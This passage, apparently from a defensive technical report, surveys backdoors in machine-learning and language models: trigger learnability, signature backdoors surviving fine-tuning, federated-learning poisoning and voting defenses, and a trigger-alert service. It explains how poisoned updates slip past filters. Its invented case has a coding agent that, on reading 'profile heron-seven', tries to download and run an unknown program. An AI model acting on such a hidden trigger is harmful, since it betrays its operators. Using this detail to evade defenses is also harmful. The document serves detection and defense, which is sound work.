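Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret number, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the products left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Kaneko also tested three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The table shows how well the attacker's and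 defender's models distinguished new triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sum with secret multipliers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

Under the hard rule, the attackers' models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

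The theorem covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, and the main difficulty is getting them. Kaneko tried using PICCOLO, the text scanner from TrojAI, to find them in models whose trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

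The result also doesn't cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key or edit the weights. A supplier could therefore carry out attacks that a stranger who poisons web pages could not.

### Further training and secret keys

Goldwasser and colleagues found that the signature backdoor usually survives when a customer fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning data contains no valid signatures, so the signature check always fails during training. With common activation functions, the gradient for the check's weights is then zero. Training without the trigger left the sleeper agents' backdoors in place for a similar reason.

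Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can convert a neural network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers and that gradient descent cannot change. A customer who fine-tuned the model would probably notice, because it would learn nothing. The proof covers only gradient descent, not pruning or compression. They left open whether the backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with the weights could survive further training.

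The attacker does not have to keep the method secret. Cryptographers normally assume that everyone knows how a scheme works and only the key is hidden. In the signature backdoor, the signing key must stay secret, but anyone can be allowed to read the verification key in the model file. In the networks with a random hidden layer, the secret is the pattern added to the input, and anyone can find it by comparing one triggered input with its original.

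The random-layer backdoors also depend on the attacker controlling the random numbers. A customer could supply these numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed training program with them. Producing the proof would take the provider considerably more computation than the training. This check would help only a customer who knows exactly which program to run, not one who relies on the provider's expertise.

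### Removal without detection

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

The paper illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each result, and the user wants to know 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, such as 80, and has the program compute 37 + 80, which gives 17, and 45 − 80, which gives 65. The program then adds 17 and 65 to get 82. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 37 + 45 would gain nothing, because the program would hardly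 ever receive that input.

The same approach works for a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender gets a safe answer for an input x* by querying the model at two random points on a line through x* and extrapolating. If the model answers 14 at a distance of 2 from x* and 12 at a distance of 1, the answer at x* should be 10, whatever the model gives there. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the extrapolated answers. The defender chooses the points so that each one, considered alone, looks like an ordinary random input, on which the model is usually accurate.

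This defense needs no access to the weights and, in its basic form, no new training data. Its main drawback is that errors can grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of input features. For a model with 100 features, an error of 0.01 could become 20. A refined version has smaller errors if the noise in the correct answers is not malicious. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a method for polynomial functions, and one that rebuilds the whole model when the correct answers depend on only a few inputs or follow a shallow decision tree.

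The guarantee requires that the model be accurate on ordinary inputs and that the correct answers be close to a known type of simple function. The defender can check the first condition with a random sample, but generally has to assume the second. The attacker may choose which input to corrupt, but must not control the correct answers or the distribution of ordinary inputs.

Averaging the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of an input requires less knowledge of the task. The 2022 paper showed that this can neutralize triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does, as long as the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. Averaging does not protect against larger triggers, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

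Neither approach is ready for language models. Nobody knows a simple function that gives the right answer to an arbitrary prompt, and changing one word of a request can completely change a coding agent's correct output. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models.

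## Devices that vote on each update in federated learning

An attacker who can only poison data has less control over a model than a supplier who can edit its weights. Federated learning gives ordinary participants some of the supplier's control, because each device sends the server updated weights instead of training examples. Developers have used it to predict the next word on phone keyboards, and hospitals have used it to train models on medical images without sharing them.

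### One round of training

Training takes many rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The server picks n of the N participating devices at random and sends them the current model G.
2. Each device trains a copy on its own data, which produces a local model Lᵢ.
3. The device sends back its update, Lᵢ − G.
4. The server combines the updates into a new model, G′ = G + (λ/N) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G).

The learning rate λ determines how far the model moves. With λ = N/n, the new model is the average of the local ones. If a weight is 0.50 and three devices send updates of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.04, the new weight is 0.54.

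Averaging dilutes a poisoned update of ordinary size, but the server cannot check how a device computed its update, and a device can send one large enough to outweigh the others. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that one device chosen for one round can insert a backdoor this way. In a test with 100 devices and the CIFAR-10 photographs, they made the shared model label cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds. The backdoor worked almost every time right after the attack, then gradually weakened, while accuracy on other images stayed the same. In a word-prediction model with about 80,000 participants, an attacker controlling eight of them achieved 50% backdoor accuracy.

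### What secure aggregation hides

The server could look for unusual updates, but an update can reveal a lot about the private data used to compute it. Newer systems therefore use secure aggregation, which reveals only the total of the updates to the server. The three devices in the example could agree on random numbers that add up to zero, such as 5, −2 and −3, and add them to their updates. The server would then receive 5.02, −1.94 and −2.96. These add up to 0.12, the correct total, but they don't reveal any device's update, so the server cannot identify which device sent a poisoned one.

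Inspecting individual updates may not help much. Honest devices have very different data, so their updates differ, and a poisoned one need not stand out. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) describes a filter designed to check updates to network intrusion detection models without exposing those updates. A backdoor still worked every time, because the poisoned updates were small and pointed in much the same direction as the filter's reference. Limiting the size of updates and adding random noise could reduce the attack success rate to 9%, but also lowered the model's score on ordinary traffic from 0.708 to 0.615.

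### BaFFLe

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, left the individual updates hidden and had devices check the combined model instead:

1. The server combines the updates into a candidate model. It picks ten devices at random and sends them the candidate and the last 21 accepted models.
2. Each device runs all these models on its own labeled data. For every class, it records the share of examples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get that class's label.
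3. The device calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per update.
4. It computes a local outlier factor for the newest set of numbers. The factor is about 1 if a point is as close to its neighbors as they are to theirs, and higher if the point is isolated.
5. If the factor is above the average for recent accepted updates, the device votes "poisoned".
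6. If at least q devices vote "poisoned", the server discards the candidate and goes back to the previous model. The number q is called the quorum.

Suppose the share of a device's photographs that the model wrongly labels as birds usually changes by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points per round. If a candidate update raises that share by 2 points, the device votes "poisoned", even if none of its photographs would activate the backdoor.

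Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 devices and on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with 3,550. The CIFAR-10 backdoor made the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds, and no voter had such pictures. With a quorum of five, BaFFLe detected every poisoned update on both datasets. The table compares false-positive rates when only the devices vote, when the server votes as well, and when the server decides alone using its own small dataset. The ranges cover different splits of the data between the server and the devices.

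| Who checks the model | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ten devices | 2.1–2.9% | 0% |
| Ten devices and the server | 2.9–4.3% | 0% |
| Server alone | 11.4–19.3% | 0–17.9% |

The perfect detection rate is based on at most 15 attacks per setting, so it is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 18%. The detection rate also depends on how many earlier models the devices compare. Andreina and colleagues chose this number after trying three values. When they used about half as many models, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST. With about ten more, the devices missed 20% to 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. The FEMNIST attack was also easy to notice because it made the model mislabel an entire class, and every voter detected it.

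The tests also included attackers who knew the method and made sure that their poisoned model looked normal on their own data. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of the three settings, while the devices and server together missed none. Attackers can't test their model on the private data of randomly chosen voters.

The extra models add to what each voter has to download. Each image classifier was about 10 megabytes, so the download came to about 200 megabytes, or 20 megabytes with compression. For a language model with 7 billion two-byte weights, 21 uncompressed versions would total almost 300 gigabytes.

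### The arithmetic of a vote

A vote can be far more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose each of ten honest voters wrongly calls a clean update "poisoned" 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of at least q false alarms is

P = Σₖ C(10, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, with k running from q to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from ten. With a quorum of five, P is about 0.006%. If each voter recognizes a poisoned update 80% of the time, the same formula with 0.8 and 0.2 gives a detection rate of 99.4%.

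Now suppose three of the ten voters are dishonest. They always vote "poisoned" on a clean update, so it is rejected if just two of the seven honest voters make the same mistake. They always vote "clean" on a poisoned update, so it is rejected only if five of the seven honest voters recognize it. The table shows the results for three quorums.

| Quorum | Clean update rejected, all honest | Clean update rejected, three liars | Poison detected, all honest | Poison detected, three liars |
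|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 30% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 4.4% | 99.4% | 85% |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 0.4% | 97% | 58% |

Rejecting a clean update wastes only one round of training, but accepting a poisoned one puts a backdoor in every device's model. With secure aggregation, the server also cannot identify and exclude the sender, so the attacker can try again. If the detection rate is 85%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about an 80% chance of getting at least one poisoned update accepted.

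Choosing new voters at random each round makes it less likely that three or more are dishonest. If 1% of a large population of devices is dishonest, a group of ten voters includes three or more dishonest devices about once in 9,000 rounds. If 10% are dishonest, this happens in 7% of rounds.

In the tests with attackers who knew the method, up to half of the voters misjudged a poisoned model. Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe could tolerate three in ten voters lying, because the honest voters who were right would outnumber them. But if half of the seven honest voters were wrong, only three or four would vote correctly, which is below the quorum of five used in the main tests.

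The calculation also assumes that the voters make independent mistakes. If a backdoor has no visible effect on the kind of data most devices have, those devices will all miss it, and adding voters with similar data will not help.

### CrowdGuard

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, argue that error rates are the wrong thing to check, because attackers try to keep a model's answers to ordinary inputs unchanged. In their system, participants examine the activations of every layer, and they check each submitted model separately:

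1. The server sends every participant the local models that the others submitted.
2. Each participant runs its own data through these models and the previous shared model. For each layer, it measures how far a submitted model's activations are from those of the shared model.
3. It divides this distance by the corresponding distance for its own local model, which it assumes to be clean. It then subtracts 1 from the ratio and squares the result, keeping the sign. A ratio of 1.1 becomes 0.01, while a ratio of 3 becomes 4, so large differences stand out.
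4. It reduces the results to one number per model and uses statistical tests to check whether the numbers above the median are distributed like those below it. If they are not, it splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller cluster as poisoned and repeats the tests on the rest.
5. It sends the server a list that marks each model as clean or poisoned.
6. The server divides the lists into two clusters, discards the smaller one and adopts the most common list in the larger one.

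The last step makes it harder for malicious participants to take advantage of honest mistakes. Suppose nine of 20 participants are malicious and mark every model as clean. Nine of the 11 honest participants correctly mark all nine poisoned models, but the other two miss the same one. A simple majority vote would accept that model by 11 votes to nine. But the two mistaken lists resemble the other honest lists much more than the malicious ones, so they end up in the larger cluster, where nine of the 11 lists are identical and correct. This works only if most participants are honest, since otherwise the server would discard the honest lists.

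Sending local models to other participants would normally expose the private data that secure aggregation is meant to protect. CrowdGuard therefore runs the checks in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory the rest of the computer cannot read. Before sending any models, the server and participants can use a procedure called attestation to confirm remotely which program is running there. A malicious participant can still feed false data to the correct program and get a misleading list. The design also assumes that nobody can extract secrets from the hardware, although researchers have found ways to do so.

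Rieger and colleagues tested CrowdGuard on CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits, usually with 20 participants, nine of them malicious. In their main test, CrowdGuard reduced the backdoor's accuracy from 80% to 0%, while accuracy on ordinary images was 62%, the same as without an attack. They report that it detected every poisoned model with no false positives in almost every setting, including one with 100 participants and 49 attackers. The exception was the first round of training from random weights, when CrowdGuard accepted every model. The attack failed to implant the backdoor in that round, and CrowdGuard detected all the poisoned models in the next. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds on the protected hardware and 18.1 seconds on the same processor without protection.

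In another of their tests, BaFFLe failed to stop an attack, and the backdoor reached 80% accuracy. They ran this test early in training, giving BaFFLe 30 clean rounds starting at round 100. Andreina and colleagues had turned BaFFLe on only after 500 rounds or on a fully trained model, because error rates change sharply in early training. The comparison shows that BaFFLe can fail, but not how often it would fail under the conditions it was designed for.

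CrowdGuard's perfect record did not last either. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) reports backdoors that reached 96% to 100% accuracy with CrowdGuard in place when three of the ten participants were attackers.

### When no voter has the trigger

A voting device that doesn't have the trigger never observes the target behavior, so it can detect only the side effects of planting the backdoor. For example, a model that has learned to label some cars as birds may also make a few more mistakes on ordinary cars and birds, which BaFFLe checks for. CrowdGuard checks for side effects in the activations, which can change even when the labels don't.

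Voting doesn't help if a poisoned update has no side effects on the voters' data. Each device would then flag a poisoned update only as often as a clean one, which is 5% of the time in the example, and ten honest devices would detect 0.006% of attacks. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues would get past BaFFLe because the backdoored model gives the same answers to ordinary inputs as the clean model. Even a successful vote doesn't reveal the trigger to the server, whereas an alert from a commercial product could include the suspicious input.

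Voting devices are more likely to detect a backdoor if its trigger occurs naturally. For example, if the trigger is a striped wall behind a car, a device with correctly labeled photographs of such cars would measure the model's errors on them. This is one reason to draw voters from a large and varied population.

Later studies disagree about how much can be learned from behavior on clean inputs. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes BaFFLe's reliance on errors. In its method, the server runs each submitted model on a small set of clean test images and calculates how different the model's outputs are for every pair of images. The server then compares these patterns across devices and removes outliers until none remain. Across 30 attack settings, the method had an average F1 score, which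 combines precision and recall, of 97.6%. But the server needs clean test data. It also has to see each device's model, so the method does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) report much worse results for defenses that compare each device with a trusted reference. In models that detect network intrusions, the attack success rate stayed at about 95% with every defense when the trigger changed the input strongly. With a weak trigger, one defense lowered the rate to 10%. They conclude that knowledge of the trigger, not the comparison of behavior, suppressed the backdoor.

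### Comparing suspected triggers

Devices can try to reconstruct the trigger themselves. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) introduces Argus, a system with no central server in which each device exchanges models with a few neighbors. When a device receives a model, it searches for a small patch that makes the model assign images to one class, much as Neural Cleanse does. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbors what patches they found in the same model, and rejects the model if enough of the patches are similar.

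This comparison removes many false positives. A device with mostly cat pictures produces a model that leans toward "cat", which can look like a backdoor. But the patches that different neighbors find in such a model look random and unrelated, because each patch depends on that neighbor's data. If the model has a real backdoor, the neighbors tend to find patches that resemble the planted trigger and therefore one another.

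Biswas and colleagues tested networks of 16 devices, two of them malicious. When the CIFAR-10 images were distributed most unevenly, Argus lowered the attack success rate from 78% to 6.9%. Accuracy on clean images was 45.6%, compared with 48.4% when the malicious devices were known. When devices used only their own searches, they rejected 82% of models, but comparing patches reduced this to 14%.

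Malicious neighbors can shield each other by reporting nothing suspicious, or support a false accusation against an honest device. Argus therefore requires more confirmations than the expected number of attackers, and the sender needs enough honest neighbors to provide them. Argus looks only for small patches, so it is not designed for the CIFAR-10 backdoor in BaFFLe's tests, where the trigger is a striped wall behind a car.

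### Dishonest and mistaken voters

Nobody can check a vote in BaFFLe, because it depends on private data. *PoCQ* (2026) makes part of each vote checkable by having devices publish the measurements behind it. If a validator, a device that judges others' updates, rejects an honest update as too large, anyone can recompute the size and expose the false accusation, and the system then permanently removes the validator. In *DICE* (2026), validators first submit a hash of their results and reveal the results only after the group has agreed on a fingerprint. This keeps them from changing their results after seeing what others reveal. These checks can show that a validator broke the rules, but not whether private test data is genuine.

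Honest participants can also introduce a backdoor if they unknowingly collect poisoned examples. *ProtegoFed* (2026), which deals with federated fine-tuning of language models, points out that earlier defenses only address deliberately malicious participants. If most participants used the same poisoned dataset, most of the submitted models would contain the backdoor, and a method that looks for outliers could reject the clean ones.

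Another approach limits the damage done by attackers who get through. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) divides the devices into groups that each train a separate model, and the models vote on every prediction. Each device belongs to one group, so m malicious devices can corrupt at most m models. Suppose 13 of 20 models would give the correct label and four would give the most popular wrong one. Four attackers in different groups could switch four votes from the correct label to the wrong one, changing the count from 13–4 to 9–8. The prediction would still be correct, but a fifth attacker in another group could reverse it.

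This guarantee holds even if nobody detects the backdoor or knows anything about the trigger. However, the models must agree when nobody attacks, which is difficult if each group has seen only some of the classes. Nakada and colleagues therefore put devices with different kinds of data in the same group, and their system tolerated almost twice as many malicious devices as random grouping did. Users of the system must run every group's model for each prediction. The vote also needs a fixed list of possible answers, such as the classes of an image classifier, so it can't be used with a language model writing free text.

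## What an alert about a suspected trigger would contain and how it would be checked

When a monitor raises an alarm during a live request, the operator often has the trigger somewhere in the saved input, unlike a device voting in federated learning. But the operator usually can't replace the model or warn its other users.

Antivirus programs already report suspicious files to antivirus companies, and crash reporters such as Windows Error Reporting send software companies details of program failures. No comparable service appears to exist for suspected triggers, so anyone starting one would have to build it from existing methods.

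### A constructed case

In this invented case, a logistics company runs a coding agent on a checkpoint that a supplier fine-tuned from a published base model. The company has added an adapter trained on its own code.

An engineer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads a configuration file that contains the phrase "profile heron-seven", then writes a command to download a program from an unfamiliar address and run it. The download fails because the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that here blocks unapproved network connections. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends both sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic. A monitor similar to ConfGuard also raises an alarm, because the model gave each of 31 consecutive tokens a probability above 0.99.

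The alert then goes through five steps:

1. Monitoring software on the device stops the agent and saves the complete input and the settings of the run.
2. The operator's security staff look for an innocent explanation, such as a build script that normally makes this download. They find none, remove private text from the input and send an alert to the central service.
3. The service's staff look for other alerts about the same checkpoint and try to reproduce the behavior on isolated computers.
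4. The supplier, as the model's developer, receives the confirmed trigger privately, withdraws the checkpoint and looks for the training examples responsible.
5. Other users receive a notice identifying the checkpoint, stop using it and search their logs for earlier activations.

Crash-reporting services group reports by program, version and where in the code the failure occurred, so thousands of reports about one bug become a single case. A service that collects alerts about suspected triggers could group them by checkpoint and behavior.

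Antivirus data from one case can help investigators find others. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign against software developers. Investigators first identified a few malicious code repositories using data from Microsoft's Defender security software, then searched public code-hosting sites for similar names and coding patterns and found more. Staff at a trigger service could likewise check other models from the same supplier or trained on the same data.

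### What the alert contains

The service's staff need enough information to repeat the incident without access to the company's systems.

| Part of the alert | In the constructed case |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Hashes of the fine-tuned checkpoint, the adapter and the base model |
| Suspected trigger | "profile heron-seven", with the rest of the file redacted |
| Behavior | A command to download and run a program, which the sandbox blocked |
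| Expected behavior | A change to one test, with no network use |
| Detector | Name and version, score of 31, threshold of 10 |
| Steps to reproduce | Prompt format, sampling settings, random seed, date, connected tools and permissions |
| Checks so far | Same command in 9 of 10 reruns, and no request for a download anywhere in the input |

A quantized copy of a model has a different hash from the original, but the backdoor may still work in it, so the alert also has to record which published file the operator's copy came from.

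A suspected trigger may be a set of circumstances rather than a phrase. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company trained models to repair flaws in program code. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the models also added a line that printed a harmless message. They recognized the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to find. An alert about such a model would have to describe the circumstances, and a log without file paths would omit part of the trigger.

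The detector's version and score matter because a false-positive rate may hold only for models trained in a certain way. Khilar found that two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the alarm threshold. Adjusting for the overall size of each model's weight changes removed both false positives. If alerts include raw scores, the service's staff can correct past scores after a discovery like this.

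### Reproducing the behavior

The service's staff first repeat the run exactly, then change one thing at a time. The table shows the results they would expect from each of three possible causes.

| Test | Backdoor from the supplier's fine-tuning | Prompt injection | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, same checkpoint | Call recurs | Call recurs | Call may recur |
| Same input, base model | No call | Call often recurs | Call may recur |
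| Suspected trigger in unrelated files | Call recurs | No call without the hidden instructions | No call |
| Unrelated decoy phrases in the same files | No call | No call | No call |

They also run the supplier's checkpoint without the company's adapter. If the call still occurs, the backdoor isn't in the adapter alone.

Suppose the phrase "profile heron-seven" leads to the network call in 46 of 50 harmless files, decoy phrases never do, and the base model never makes the call in 50 runs with the real phrase. If those 50 runs are independent, they rule out a call rate of 6% or more in the base model at the 95% confidence level. Repeated runs also help detect backdoors that work only some of the time.

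*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested adapters in a similar way, with the real trigger among a set of other opening phrases. The most effective phrase had an attack success rate of 2% on a clean adapter, and also on an adapter trained with five poisoned examples, which were too few to create a working backdoor. The highest rate was 28% with 15 poisoned examples, 53% with 20, and 100% with 25. The adapter trained with 25 also responded to several phrases other than its trigger, which raised the average rate over the whole set to 30%. A decoy that resembles the suspected trigger may therefore activate a real backdoor, so the staff should include decoys that share no words with the suspected trigger.

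The comparison with the base model can mislead in two ways. If the base model contains the backdoor, it will also make the call, so the staff need an unrelated model for comparison. Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to follow instructions hidden in a file, so a prompt injection might work on the supplier's version but not on the base.

Reading the part of the input that caused the call helps with both problems. *AttnTrace* (2025) introduces a method that uses a model's attention weights to find the passages in its context that led to an output. If the passage is a comment containing an instruction to download a file, prompt injection is the likely cause. A phrase with no apparent connection to downloading suggests a backdoor, though it could also be a natural trojan like those Reese and colleagues found in clean models.

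### How much each piece of evidence adds

Many alerts would contain only a scanner's score, which is weak evidence if backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 models in a repository are backdoored. Zeng and colleagues' detector for edited neurons caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. At those rates, it would flag about 91 of the backdoored models and 9,690 of the clean ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged models would be backdoored.

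Bayes' rule gives the same result in the form of odds:

odds after = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

The odds before the scan are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies them by 91.4/9.7, or about 9.4, which raises them to about 1 to 106.

A second method multiplies the odds again if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Bulut's summary of weight changes has a detection rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2.2%, so it multiplies the odds by about 39. Suppose a suspected trigger works on 90% of the remaining backdoored models and 0.1% of the clean ones. The reproduction test then multiplies the odds by 900. The table shows how many models remain if each method examines only those that the previous one flagged.

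| Evidence | Backdoored models left | Clean models left | Share backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Scanner for edited neurons | 91 | 9,690 | 0.9% |
| Summary of weight changes | 78 | 212 | 27% |
| Reproduction test | 70 | 0.2 | 99.7% |

This is an illustration, because the researchers tested the two detectors on different kinds of backdoor and nobody has run both on the same models. The starting figure is also a guess. In November 2026, Pogorelec reported that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique. If only 1 in 100,000 models were backdoored, the same three results would leave a probability of about 77%. But a model that has just tried to download an unknown program is already more suspicious than one picked at random.

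Running the same detector again on the same weights provides almost no new evidence. A program without random steps would flag the same 91 backdoored models and 9,690 clean ones, so multiplying the odds by 9.4 a second time would wrongly raise the probability from 0.9% to 8%. The service would make the same mistake if 50 companies scanned one checkpoint and it counted their alerts as 50 pieces of evidence. Fifty live incidents at different companies, all involving the same phrase, would be much stronger evidence.

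Different detectors can also make mistakes for the same reason. The low learning rate that caused errors in Khilar's detector might cause errors in other programs that measure weight changes. A test of the model's behavior is more likely to provide independent evidence.

### From a confirmed failure to the training data

Once the service has confirmed the trigger, the supplier can look for the poisoned examples. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced the first method for tracing a single failure back to the training data this way. It needs the model, all its training data, and the input and wrong output from the incident:

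1. For each training example, calculate how the last layer's weights would change if the model unlearned that example. To do this, the program uses a target answer that gives every class the same probability.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. For each cluster, briefly retrain a copy of the model to give that neutral answer on the cluster's examples and the usual answers on all others.
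4. Give the retrained copy the input from the incident. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, the cluster is innocent, and the program sets it aside.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and continue until no more clusters can be set aside.

In a test with a yellow square as the trigger, the original model had an average loss of 0.09 on the wrong answer, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. The loss was 0.02 (98%) after unlearning an innocent cluster and 6.91 (0.1%) after unlearning a poisoned one.

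Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, including a face-recognition backdoor with eyeglasses as the trigger. At least 98.4% of the examples the program identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. Attackers who knew the method and tried to disguise their examples lowered these figures by only a few percentage points. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

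The method can also help rule out a backdoor. An ordinary error depends on many parts of the training data, so unlearning either of the first two clusters should change it. In the tests, the program never wrongly attributed an ordinary error or an adversarial example to poisoning.

Most of the backdoor tests poisoned 10% of the examples, much more than someone attacking a language model would need. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the method does worse when the training data is unbalanced. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tested the method on code-writing models, using 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones for most attacks. It missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack.

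Their own method, CodeTracer, starts from a user's report of malicious code:

1. A language model describes what makes the reported code unsafe and extracts the malicious part.
2. A program that measures similarity between pieces of code finds the 500 training files closest to that part.
3. The language model compares each file with its description and marks those with the same unsafe behavior.

CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned examples in tests of eight attacks. Removing the examples it marked reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less. A trace took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. But in one test CodeTracer also marked 40 clean files, about twice the number of poisoned ones. These false positives do little harm if the supplier only wants to delete suspicious files, but they make the results too unreliable for accusing whoever contributed the files.

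CodeTracer would suit the constructed case if the poisoned examples contain code that resembles the download command. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for language models in general that compares activations instead. The program computes a two-part signature for each training example and for the reported incident. The first part is the activations at the end of the prompt, and the second is how the activations at the start of the answer would have to change to make that answer more likely. The program then ranks the training examples by how similar their signatures are to the incident's.

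On three backdoored models with 7 to 8 billion weights, at least 99.7% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned. With older methods based on weight gradients, at most 10% of the top 100 were. The program can also score each token in a training example, which could reveal the full trigger if the alert contained only part of it.

A supplier who fine-tuned a model through another company's service has the training data but not the weights. *Daunce* (2025) reports some success in this situation with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. Poisoned examples consistently appeared among the top results, though the evidence is a random selection of cases.

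The results also depend on how the alert describes the failure. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested data in which some examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that did not match the answers. The description of the bad behavior that worked best for finding one kind of example was not the best for finding the other. An alert containing the exact command would therefore be much more useful than one containing only "The agent behaved strangely."

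### Private text in alerts

The configuration file in the constructed case could contain passwords or customer data. Before sending anything, the operator's staff can delete half the file, rerun the agent in the sandbox and see whether the call still occurs. If it doesn't, they restore that half and delete the other. If the trigger is on a single line, about ten rounds of this will find it in a 1,000-line file. They can then replace any remaining names and numbers with invented ones and rerun the test, because redaction can destroy a trigger.

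If companies sent a hash of the phrase instead of the phrase itself, the service could match identical triggers from different companies without reading them. But a hash gives short phrases little protection because they are easy to guess. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows only about a billion two-token phrases, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them quickly. Hashes also fail to match if two triggers differ by a single character.

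A better solution is to send information in stages, as some crash reporters do. The first message contains only the model's fingerprints, the type of behavior and the detector's score. The service asks for the redacted input only if the case looks new or serious. A trigger may depend on a whole codebase, as it did on the Linux kernel in AISLE's test. If that codebase is private, the operator can run the service's tests locally and send only the results, but the service then has to trust them.

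### False reports and compromised models

A competitor might send a false alert to damage a supplier's reputation. But others can check an alert that includes a complete input and a public checkpoint, unlike a vote based on private data in federated learning. The service's staff can rerun the input on the checkpoint and compare the checkpoint's hash with the supplier's signed list, in case the sender planted a backdoor in a private copy.

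An accusation can be false even when the reported behavior is reproducible. Models without backdoors also respond badly to jailbreaks and adversarial examples, so a sender could find such an input and call it a planted trigger. The service should therefore report the dangerous behavior separately from any claim about its cause.

Shan and colleagues warn of a more elaborate deception, in which an attacker designs a failure so that the trace leads to an innocent data provider. They recommend that a person review the evidence before anyone assigns blame, and that the developer keep reliable records of where the data came from. Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly and also recommend human review.

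Separate software should record the agent's input, output and network traffic, and store them where the agent cannot change them. The agent should not write the alert, because a backdoored model could leave out the trigger or describe the network call as routine.

An alert can also be dangerous to the people who receive it, because it contains a working trigger. If the service used an agent based on the same checkpoint to sort its mail, reading the alert could activate the agent's backdoor. Antivirus companies handle malware samples on isolated machines for a similar reason. The service could encrypt stored triggers and have an unrelated model, without tools or network access, do the initial sorting.

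### Publishing the trigger

Operators need the trigger to search their logs, but publishing it gives it to anyone who wants to attack a system that still runs the checkpoint. The original attacker would also learn that someone had found the trigger. The attacker could not change it in copies people have already downloaded, but could choose a different one for the next model.

The usual compromise for software flaws is to tell the developer first and publish the details after users have had time to install a fix. A trigger service could immediately publish which checkpoints are affected and the type of behavior involved, give the trigger in confidence to the supplier and known operators, and release it more widely once most of those operators have replaced the model. Waiting would protect fewer people if attackers were already using the trigger.

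Blocking the published phrase would not be a safe substitute for replacing the model, because related phrases or parts of a trigger can also activate a backdoor.

### Users who run models offline

Users who run a downloaded model on a computer that sends no data out can still check a published list of affected files. An ordinary software attack in November 2026 shows how precise such a list can be. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of a Microsoft package for building agents stole login credentials when Python started. Users of the package could check their version number against those two without sending any information.

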